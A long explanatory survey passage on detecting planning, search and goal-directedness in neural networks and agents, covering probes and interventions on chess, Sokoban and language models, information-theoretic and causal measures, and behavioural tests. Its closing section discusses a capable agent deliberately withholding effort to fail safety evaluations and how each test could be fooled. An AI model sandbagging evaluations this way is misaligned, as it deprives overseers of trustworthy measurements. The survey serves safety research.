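Cruz traced the look-ahead as far as the seventh move, with weaker effects for later moves. He also found evidence that the network weighs alternative lines, using 609 puzzles with two nearly equal lines. He cautions that the results can't establish whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

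Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed each layer's activations through the network's output stage to obtain the moves it would choose at that depth. Playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 351 at the input to 2268 at the end, but the entropy over moves stayed roughly constant from layer to layer. The layers changed which moves the network preferred without concentrating the probability on fewer moves. For example, a network can go from giving three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to giving them 10%, 30% and 60%. Its favourite move changes, but the entropy is 1.3 bits both times.

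A detector that relied on falling entropy would therefore probably have missed this network. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Sandmann and colleagues measured entropy on 10,000 ordinary game positions, not on the puzzles where look-ahead matters most. The candidates the look-ahead compares may also differ from the moves the output stage would favour at that layer.

The KL divergence would reflect the change of favourite, with a value of 1.3 bits in the example. Sandmann and colleagues tracked a related symmetric measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, between each layer's distribution over moves and the final one. It stayed high for most positions until about layer 12 and then dropped sharply. This helps show at which layer the network settles on a move, though a network that only recognised patterns could produce the same curve.

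Their main finding gives a better reason to look inside the network. In 8,648 puzzles, some intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Look-ahead still worked in these "forgotten" puzzles. Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues then tested the forgotten puzzles that showed look-ahead under patching and in which the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. When they cut the link that Jenner and colleagues had found, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles.

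The late layers seem to have overridden the answer because the network had learned to favor safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. An analyst who scored only the moves would have counted all of these puzzles as failures and taken them as evidence against look-ahead.

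### Competing paths in Sokoban

The Sokoban network comes closer to a full search, and its plans are easier to read. Bush and colleagues required a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences, and act on them. Their probes used the activations for a single square to predict the direction in which the agent would later push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board, so the network had computed something the board doesn't show directly.

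Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the agent's planned paths directly from the network's hidden state, without a probe. The hidden state consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and 59 of these mark future paths. A high value on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in the channel's direction. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to the number of channels erased. Changing the values in the box channels made the agent take a different action, chosen by the researchers, in 86.3% of attempts, compared with 82.5% when they made the same intervention through a probe.

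To study how the network selects a path, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes for a box, right then down or down then right. Both routes had similar activations at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections through which the two directions inhibit each other, both routes stayed active.

Entropy over candidate plans should work best here. If an analyst scales the two activations to add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities, their entropy should start near 1 bit, fall to 0.47 bits when one route has 90% of the total, and end near 0. With the connections removed, it should stay near 1 bit. This curve is a prediction, because Taufeeque and colleagues published the activations but not the entropies. Measuring the entropy would let an analyst compare how quickly different networks settle on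 a route, or find the levels on which a network takes longer to settle.

The same network shows why a steady fall in entropy is the wrong criterion. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it, so another route can emerge. Suppose the network first assigns 95% probability to one route and 5% to the alternative, shifts to 50% each when the first route hits an obstacle, and ends with 98% on the alternative. The entropy goes from 0.29 bits to 1 and then to 0.14. A rule that required entropy to fall at every step would reject the levels on which the network switched routes in this way.

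The entropy doesn't depend on what the competing activations represent, so two labels that inhibit each other in an image classifier would produce the same curve as the two routes. The evidence for planning was instead that the channels correspond to paths, the weights extend those paths by legal moves, and changing a path changes what the agent does.

### Planned words in language models

Research on language models has mostly looked for words planned in advance. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes both a later word (forward planning) and the earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Decoding the later word with a probe isn't enough, because a probe could also predict the future outputs of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though such a model needs no plan.

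Qwen-3 models were given prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The largest model analysed in detail, with 14 billion parameters, contained features for "accountant" that were already active before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. The interventions had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", the more common article, which a model can produce by default.

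Rhyming couplets require a longer plan, because the model reads a first line and must write a second that rhymes with it. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%. But the altered second lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did, so the models planned forward with little backward planning.

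Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the position in the text where models hold a planned rhyme. In the largest models of three families, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, before the second line began. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, because those models kept using the last word of the first line. A network may thus represent a quantity without using it to produce the answer, a distinction that *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) also makes for a network trained on arithmetic.

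By contrast, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models and concluded that implicit planning is universal from 1 billion parameters upwards. Part of the disagreement comes from which position they altered. They chose whichever position and layer had the largest effect, including the last word of the first line. Altering that word would also change the rhyme in a model that doesn't plan and only looks back at the word when it needs a rhyme.

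However, Maar and colleagues have separate evidence for backward planning. They deleted the first line and the rhyming word, then let the model complete the second line. All the models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, so the second line was leading up to it. Researchers still dispute how much of this preparation depends on a plan. Either way, none of the three studies shows a search, because a model can plan one word without comparing it with others.

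Mutual information could make these results easier to compare if the analyst measures it between the intervention and the rhyme. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to swap the activations at the line break, and the other rhyme never appears without a swap. At Gemma's best layer, the mutual information between the coin toss and the rhyme would be 0.42 bits out of a possible 1. For the Qwen and Llama models it would be close to 0, although a probe would find information about the rhyme in all three models. Because the coin toss is independent of everything else, the 0.42 bits measure the swap's effect on the rhyme and not just a correlation.

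### Proposals for measuring activations

All of these studies began with a hypothesis about what the network was planning. A general detector would have to work without one, and there are a few proposals for how it might.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest computing MEG with utility functions over a network's hidden states, but they did not test this. If the network represents its goal, a simple function of its activations might serve as a utility function that predicts its behaviour. The main difficulty is that the late layers already contain the decision, so a utility function over them could give every deterministic network the maximum score, just as a utility function over the network's own actions can.

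A utility function can overfit even if it is a simple function of an earlier layer. Suppose a layer has 4,000 units, and the utility of each of two actions is a weighted sum of them. If the hidden states in 4,000 situations are linearly independent, the weights can be chosen to reproduce any pattern of decisions in those situations, even a random one. To check for this, the analyst would have to fit the weights on some situations, score them on others, and run the same procedure on networks with random weights. A high score would then be evidence that the network represents something like a goal, but not that it searches for ways to achieve it.

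Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, proposes a metric for detecting mesa-optimizers. It defines an ideal agent's reward function as a weighted sum of three terms: curiosity (the error in the agent's predictions), empowerment, and any other goals. The analyst works out which reward function would make the network's behaviour optimal, adjusts both functions to remove differences that don't affect behaviour, and measures the distance between them. A short distance counts as high agency.

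Kapelko proposes the metric but does not compute it for any network. A more basic problem is that the reward function comes from behaviour, so a table and an engine that play the same moves are the same distance from the ideal, and the argument from memorised tables applies in full. A narrow optimizer, such as one that always sends the same file to the same address, might also score low because it is neither curious nor interested in keeping its options open. The definition also needs work, because an agent is supposed to minimise the weighted sum, and with positive weights that would mean minimising its empowerment.

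J. Bostock's *Defining Optimization in a Deeper Way* (2022) starts from a causal network, in which each variable depends on certain earlier ones. The analyst nudges one variable and measures the effect on a later one, first with the suspected optimizer free to respond and then with it held fixed. The score is the negative logarithm of the ratio of the first effect to the second. Suppose briefly opening a window would leave a room 0.2 degrees colder ten minutes later if the thermostat could react, but 0.8 degrees colder if the heater's setting stayed fixed. The thermostat cuts the effect to a quarter, so it scores 2 bits.

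Bostock applied the measure to small systems of equations. It could in principle be computed inside a neural network, with groups of units as the suspected optimizers, and it would not automatically give a table and an engine the same score. But networks contain many parts that cancel disturbances for mundane reasons. For example, a normalisation layer rescales its inputs to a standard size, so doubling them all leaves its output unchanged. If the scaling factor were held fixed, the doubling would pass through to the output, so the layer would get a very high score.

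No one appears to have published a case of using an information measure to identify an optimizer from a network's activations. Where researchers have found look-ahead or planning, they used probes, interventions and direct study of the weights.

### A validation with known answers

Before anyone trusts such a measure on a language model, it should pass a test on networks whose true status the experimenter knows. One version could use 2,000 mazes. Each input has three parts: the layout of the maze, an identification number, and 15 arrows, most of which point in the direction of the correct first move. The experimenter trains three groups of networks with the same architecture and lets each group use only one part:

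- The search group uses the layout. Its training rewards it for extending several paths step by step, scoring them and choosing the best.
- The lookup group uses the number, so it can only memorise which move goes with which maze.
- The tally group uses the arrows and keeps a running count for each direction.

Training continues until every network gives the correct move for all 2,000 mazes. The three groups then behave identically on these inputs, so every behavioural measure must give them the same score. The tally group is included because its preferences narrow over time although it never considers a path, so a detector based on falling entropy would probably raise false alarms on it. The lookup and tally groups also need training targets for their intermediate steps, or the detector might respond to how the networks were trained instead of to the search.

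The experimenter then checks that the planted search works, for example by lowering the score of the leading path and seeing whether the network switches to the runner-up. The detector must not rely on the same intervention, because its result would then only confirm the labels. The analyst can develop a measure on a first batch of networks, but must write down the layers, decoder, formula and threshold before receiving a second, unlabeled batch.

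The number of networks matters more than the number of mazes, because a thousand mazes run through one network still test only one network. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 networks ran a search and the detector caught nine. For at least half of its alarms to be correct, it can wrongly flag no more than nine of the other 990 networks, or 0.9%. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing about 330 networks without a search and getting no false alarms. If only 100 such networks were tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3% even with no false alarms in the test. At that rate, the detector would raise about 30 false alarms for every nine correct ones.

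The results for the lookup and tally groups should appear separately, since a low average could hide a high rate in one of them. The miss rate also needs an error range. If the detector finds 90 of 100 planted searches, the true miss rate could be between about 5% and 18%.

The last stage should use networks in which researchers found a search that nobody planted, because a search that arises by itself may not follow the steps an experimenter would have in mind when planting one. Taufeeque and colleagues found the main parts of their planning mechanism in five independently trained Sokoban networks. These are a start, but a detector that caught all five could still, at 95% confidence, miss up to 45% of such networks.

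## Comparing with causal and behavioural tests

An information measure summarises what an agent does in one environment. Some other tests change something, such as the effects of the agent's actions, and look at how it responds. Others compare the agent's behaviour with a rival explanation, or its performance with its abilities.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) calls a system an agent if it would adopt a different policy when its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if its customers became more sensitive to price and it knew this. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent, however well it blocks the pipe.

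Their worked example is a mouse on ice. It stands in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right without seeing where the cheese is. It moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese always chooses right.

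There are three ordinary variables: the choice D, the position X and the utility U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese. Each also has a mechanism, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism of X is the slipperiness p, and the mechanism of U is the cheese distribution q. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Look for causal arrows. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold everything else fixed, change one and see whether the other changes. Lowering q to 0.1 makes left the better choice, and so does lowering p to 0.25. A cheese-seeking mouse changes its rule in both cases, so arrows run from both mechanisms to the decision rule.
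2. Find out what the mouse values for its own sake. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to the slipperiness, so position mattered only as a means. The arrow from the cheese distribution passes this check automatically, because nothing in the model lies beyond U.
3. Check that the mouse responds because of what its choice can achieve. If its choice no longer affects its position, a cheese-seeker has no reason to respond to the cheese distribution. An arrow that survives step 2 and disappears here is called terminal.
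4. Label the variables. A terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision, so U is the utility and D the decision.

This mouse makes the same choice every time, so its choice, like the left-turner's, has no mutual information with any state. The causal test still distinguishes it from a clockwork toy that can only turn right, because the toy's rule would never change.

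### What the causal test demands

The experimenter must keep each change in place for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it, and then watch enough further trials to see what the mouse's new rule is.

Kenton and colleagues do not count an existing thermostat as an agent, because it would go on switching the heater at the same temperatures even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewired heater. They treat trained policies in the same way, since the training process adapts to a changed environment but a policy with frozen weights generally does not.

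It is hard to find an optimizer inside a network by testing whether the network adapts when its actions have new effects, because the result depends on whether it is retrained. With its weights frozen, even a network that searches could fail, because its search might rely on a fixed model of its actions' effects that is now wrong. If retraining is allowed, almost any trained network passes. An image classifier retrained with the labels "cat" and "dog" swapped would swap its answers, but this shows only that training works. Language model agents are better subjects, because an analyst can describe the change in the prompt or let the agent discover it. If the agent adapts while its weights stay fixed, retraining cannot explain it. Passing still does not prove internal search, because a large enough lookup table would adapt too.

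The number of experiments is another obstacle. A model with ten ordinary variables also has ten mechanisms, which makes 380 ordered pairs to test. If each of these 20 variables has two settings, there are 262,144 ways of holding the other 18 fixed for each pair. More efficient procedures exist. However, the proof that the labels are correct also assumes that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can set any mechanism to any deterministic rule. Ryan Carey, commenting on zac_kenton's (2022) forum post *Discovering Agents*, observed that the idea works well when the variables divide neatly into ordinary ones and mechanisms. They may not for a language model, since a sentence in its prompt can be both an observation and a description of how the world works.

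The labels also depend on what the analyst includes in the model. If the model leaves out the true utility, the procedure labels whatever leads to it as the utility instead. The procedure identifies two agents with the same utility as one agent, but it can also find several agents within one system. Kenton and colleagues apply it on paper to a training method in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts their reward. The procedure identifies the actor and critic as two agents with different utilities, because the actor adapts to the critic's predictions and the critic adapts to the environment.

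The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer because a causal arrow is either present or absent. A single change that alters the system's rule is enough for a yes, but failing to find one proves less. For example, raising p from 0.75 to 0.9 leaves right as the better choice, so an analyst who tried only that change would see no response even from a mouse that cares only about cheese. The test also gives no quantity to compare across systems, because a system that adapts to one rare change gets the same label as one that adapts to every change.

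### Information under intervention

Bits can also measure causal influence, provided someone intervenes. Suppose days and nights are equally long and a timer keeps a streetlamp on exactly when it is dark. The lamp and daylight then share 1 bit of mutual information, but covering the lamp at noon would not turn it on, and switching it on at noon would not make it night.

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, study a version of mutual information that takes this into account. An experimenter sets X to values drawn from a distribution p′, independently of everything else, and measures the uncertainty about Y that remains on average. The causal information gain is

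H(Y) − Σ p′(x) H(Y | do(X = x)),

where do(X = x) means that the experimenter sets X to x instead of waiting to observe it. For the lamp and the daylight, this is 0.

Unlike mutual information, the causal gain can be negative. Suppose the weather is cold or mild with equal chance, and a thermostat turns the heater on only when it is cold, so the room is always at the right temperature. Because the temperature never varies, it has no mutual information with the heater, and observation alone would not reveal the heater's influence. Now suppose an experimenter sets the heater by tossing a coin. With the heater forced on, the room is right in cold weather and too hot in mild weather. With it forced off, the room is too cold in cold weather and right in mild weather. Either way, the temperature has 1 bit of uncertainty, compared with 0 bits under the thermostat, so the causal gain is 0 − 1 = −1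 bit.

An alternative is to measure ordinary mutual information, which can't be negative, after the intervention. When the coin sets the heater, the room is at the right temperature half the time, too hot a quarter of the time and too cold a quarter of the time. The temperature's entropy is 1.5 bits, of which 1 bit remains once the heater's setting is known, so the heater and the temperature share 0.5 bits.

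Which variable to randomise depends on the claim. To show that an agent's actions depend on the state, the analyst should randomise the state, which is easy for a network that runs in a simulator. To show that its actions affect the world, the analyst should randomise the actions. For example, in the empty grid with four possible targets, the agent's first move shares 2 bits with its final position only because its unrecorded target determines both. If the analyst picks the first move at random and the agent has time to correct it, the agent still ends at its target, and the first move shares no information with the final position.

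### Recovery from a disturbance

If a system corrects its course after a disturbance, that is evidence of steering. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way.

One example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it runs, the next steps start correcting the change. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Even this program does not recover from every change. Changing the estimate to −1 sends it to −√2, and with Flint's step size, changing the estimate to 100 makes the steps grow without limit.

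A tree passes the test because it keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch. Billiard balls fail because moving one changes where they all come to rest, and a satellite fails because a push leaves it in a new orbit. The bottle cap also fails, since a water molecule placed outside the bottle does not tend to go back in.

The test suits software agents well. An analyst could delete one of the agent's files halfway through a task, see whether the agent restores it, and repeat the experiment with the agent switched off. The repeat is needed because passive systems also recover. For example, a ball released anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom, so it would pass the test. Flint accepts this result and grades systems by how many kinds of disturbance they can handle and how easily their target can be changed. A robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over a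 barrier that would otherwise stop it. Altering a few bits of the robot's memory would change its target, but no tiny change would make the ball roll somewhere else.

The definition applies to whole systems, and Flint thinks that asking which part does the optimizing often has no answer. Someone who earns money needs a liver, but the liver isn't trying to earn money. This limits the definition's use for finding an optimizer inside a network, because observing that the whole agent recovers from a disturbance doesn't show which part is responsible.

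### Agents and devices

Experiments on a suspected agent aren't always possible. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use only a record of what the system observed and did. They compare two explanations for it. A device follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, whereas an agent acts to achieve a goal in its environment. Let M_d be the average probability that a list of devices gives to the observed actions, and M_g the corresponding average for a list of agents. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

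P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried this on an object moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each agent on their list had the goal of reaching one balloon and sometimes made mistakes. Each device selected its next move based on the previous move and the type of cell in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion error-free rules. The table gives the negative log probability of the behaviour under each explanation, in nats, so a lower number means a better fit.

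| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning on meeting a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

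The straight path favours an agent by 6.85 nats, or odds of about 940 to 1. The object that changed its goal partway counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for such changes. With a fixed goal, the agent explanation scores 92.1 and the device explanation fits better, so an unrecorded change of goal can produce a wrong result here, as it did with the information measures. The test gives random movement a 92% probability of being a device, although a uniform guess would have scored 138.6, better than both explanations. A "device" result may therefore mean only that the agents on the list fit even worse.

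MEG gave the left-turner the maximum score because it compares the goal only with a uniform guess. Here the goal also has to explain the behaviour better than the rule "always turn left", and it can't, so the evidence stays roughly even. This is a clear improvement, but the result now depends on the lists of goals and devices. Devices that could remember positions might fit the straight path to the balloon as well as an agent does.

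One way to avoid choosing a list of devices is to include every computable device and favour short programs. But a device can contain a planning program, so any agent can also be described as a device, with a description longer only by the length of that program. This limits the advantage of the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising slow programs, which loosens this limit because planning takes time.

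By their account, the thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is easier to explain as an agent, even without its tree search, because the goal of winning is simpler to describe than the network's weights. A positive result therefore indicates goal-directedness but doesn't imply internal search.

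Kenton and colleagues object that no description of a single two-way choice can be much shorter than the choice itself. They also object that the rock in the pipe could pass as an agent, because the test uses only a system's actual behaviour. The method has had little testing, since the experiments used only small grid worlds, as Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*.

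### Performance and ability

All the tests so far can confuse a lack of ability with a lack of purpose. A clumsy agent that badly wants to reach a balloon may look aimless. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues separate the two by estimating how well a model would do if it made full use of its abilities. The score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance).

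The score is 0 for a model that does no better than chance and 1 for a model that fully uses its capabilities, even if those capabilities are weak.

In the simplest of their four tasks, the model is given three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm tall. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, but the model can measure as often as it likes. In a separate test, the model estimates the height of a single block, and the researchers record its errors. They then add such errors to the true heights, pick the two blocks that seem tallest, and repeat this 10,000 times to predict how well the model would do if it used its full ability.

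With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's errors on single blocks imply that it could average 17.2 cm, but its towers average 16.3 cm. Its score is its actual gain over random pairs divided by the gain it could have achieved, which is 1.3/2.2, or 0.59.

In the second task, the model is told the heights of the blocks and must work out how to make two towers as nearly equal in height as possible. In the third, it must also build the towers, while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and a fifth of the status messages include a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The fourth is the same as the third, except that the model isn't told the heights. The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task for each number of blocks.

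Most models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the first and last tasks the uncertainty was too large to tell whether they scored below 1. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but no better than the other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. The length of the conversation did not explain the decline.

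The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar when a tower kept collapsing and the models could choose whether to rebuild it. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but even then it stayed well below its predicted best. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its towers worse. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, though the method would still apply to them.

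Its main assumption is that models use their full ability on the small subtasks. If the model in the example had measured just as carelessly when asked about single blocks, the prediction would have been 16.3 cm and its score 1. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may be poor at combining steps or may be pursuing another objective that training could have given it, such as keeping its answers short. Everitt and colleagues measure directedness only towards the goal in the prompt.

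### Judging actions by the agent's own beliefs

An agent can also fail because it misperceives its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues look inside the model to find out how it represents its surroundings. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate fully visible mazes on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. It chose optimal moves less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as heading for one corner.

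Other mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without a door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When the maze offered two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games and that its instructions don't always override this association. The results would fit either a habit or a goal of collecting keys. Reading the 17% as attraction would also require knowing how often the model crosses the same square when it is empty. The success rate fell from 75.5% to 71.4% when a key was on one of two equal routes, a difference of only about four runs in a hundred. Still, an information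 measure or a success rate alone would have missed the pattern, which the researchers found by deliberately placing a key as a lure.

For the internal part, they trained a small neural network to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. It was right about 70% of the time, while a linear probe reached only 39% on the 11-by-11 grids. The decoded maps were blurred, nearly always marking the goal's true square but often marking its neighbours too. They then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on these maps. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map.

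That last figure suggests that many errors came from a wrong map rather than a lack of purpose, but it needs a baseline, because a randomly chosen wrong move would also fit the decoded map some of the time. The results also don't show that the model uses the map. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read them, had no effect on the model's moves. Replacements changed its moves only when made across all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. The maps are therefore only weak evidence of how the model chooses its moves, though they are good evidence of what it represents.

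### Can behaviour reveal beliefs?

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an agent's behaviour often doesn't reveal its beliefs, even when the observer knows the agent's goal and the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training. This is a reason to decode an agent's beliefs rather than infer them from its behaviour.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Treatment A helps 40% of patients and treatment B helps 60%, so the AI chooses B. B helps all of the 40% of patients who have good blood pressure, and A helps half of them. Then every patient starts taking a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure. The data show how the treatments work for the 40% who already had it, but the other 60% may respond differently. B might now help anywhere from 40% to 100%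 of all patients, and A from 20% to 80%, so B's advantage could be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points. The researchers construct two models of the world that fit the training data perfectly. In one, B helps 80% of patients under the new conditions and A helps 20%. In the other, B helps 40% and A helps 80%. An observer can't tell which model the AI uses, so can't predict its choice.

If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, no data from the original environment can rule out either treatment. So a goal that predicts an agent perfectly in testing may predict it badly elsewhere, because the agent's behaviour also depends on its beliefs about the new situation.

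Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the agent in more environments narrows the range of possible choices. Watching the AI treat a few patients who take the second drug could settle this case. *General agents contain world models* (2025) goes further and gives a method for recovering an agent's model of its environment from its policy. The recovered model can be made as accurate as desired if the agent can achieve long enough sequences of goals, even with a high failure rate. The theorem guarantees nothing for goals that take a single step. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) adds that when an agent is competent at only some goals, an observer can construct a false model under which the same policy still looks competent. The method is therefore useful for very general agents but of little use for a narrow optimizer that does one thing well.

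Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is a fact about an agent's goal to recover. Goals are difficult to specify exactly, and they may also be hard to identify when other agents are involved. Suppose two mice want the same cheese and one walks away. The other has to work out whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell to choose its own best move. Each mouse's behaviour then depends on its model of the other, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MEG doesn't capture this because it treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment. The causal test does allow for several agents, but it assumes that they all play optimally.

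They also object to looking for goals inside networks. Goals may depend partly on the outside world, as when a mouse searches for something yellow that happens to be cheese, and different networks may pursue the same goal by different means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking inside networks in general, because the probes may be at fault, as the researchers acknowledge, and because the studies that found plans in chess and Sokoban networks used activations from one network at a time instead of comparing weights across many.

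Rajcic and Søgaard concede that such measures can be useful if analysts state their assumptions, and that comparing performance with ability may deal with some of their examples. In the cage without cheese, for instance, every policy earns the same, so the ratio that Everitt and colleagues use becomes 0/0, an undefined score that is less misleading than MEG's zero. Rajcic and Søgaard propose instead to watch agents in realistic simulations and record features such as persistence, without deciding beforehand what the goal is. That would help with unlisted goals, as long as the simulation includes situations in which the agent would pursue them.

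### Four cases compared

A capable agent that withholds effort is the hardest case for all of these tests, because it partly controls what they measure. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with misaligned goals might deliberately fail a safety evaluation. Some deliberate failures can be detected. If an agent knows the answers to 20 questions with four options each and gets every one wrong, its answers still depend on the questions, and random guessing would produce that score only about three times in a thousand. But if the agent answers at random, its results look the same as those of an agent that knows nothing.

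In the table below, the thermostat's heater is on half the time, and the chess lookup table is the one that matches an engine move for move. The agent in an unchanging world seeks cheese that is always on its left.

| | Mutual information of state and action | Causal test | Disturbance test | Agent or device | Performance against ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 bit | No, unless its designers count as part of it | Passes: the room returns to 20 degrees | About even | Close to 1 |
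| Memorised table | Same as for the engine | No, unless its makers count as part of it | Passes from any position it covers | Agent | Close to 1 |
| Agent in an unchanging world | 0 | Yes, if it can learn that the cheese has moved | Passes if it returns after a push | About even | 1 |
| Capable agent that withholds effort | Anything from 0 to the maximum | No, if it also hides that it can adapt | May fail on purpose | Often device, unless failing is a listed goal | Below 1, or 1 if it holds back on subtasks too |
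| Access needed | Records of states and actions | Control of mechanisms, often with retraining | A way to interfere during a run | Records of behaviour, a model of the environment, and lists of goals and devices | Separate tests of each ability |
| Typical error | Accepts any dependence, with or without a goal | Rejects competent systems that cannot adapt | Accepts passive systems such as a ball in a valley | Changes its answer with the lists | Mistakes trouble combining steps for lack of effort |
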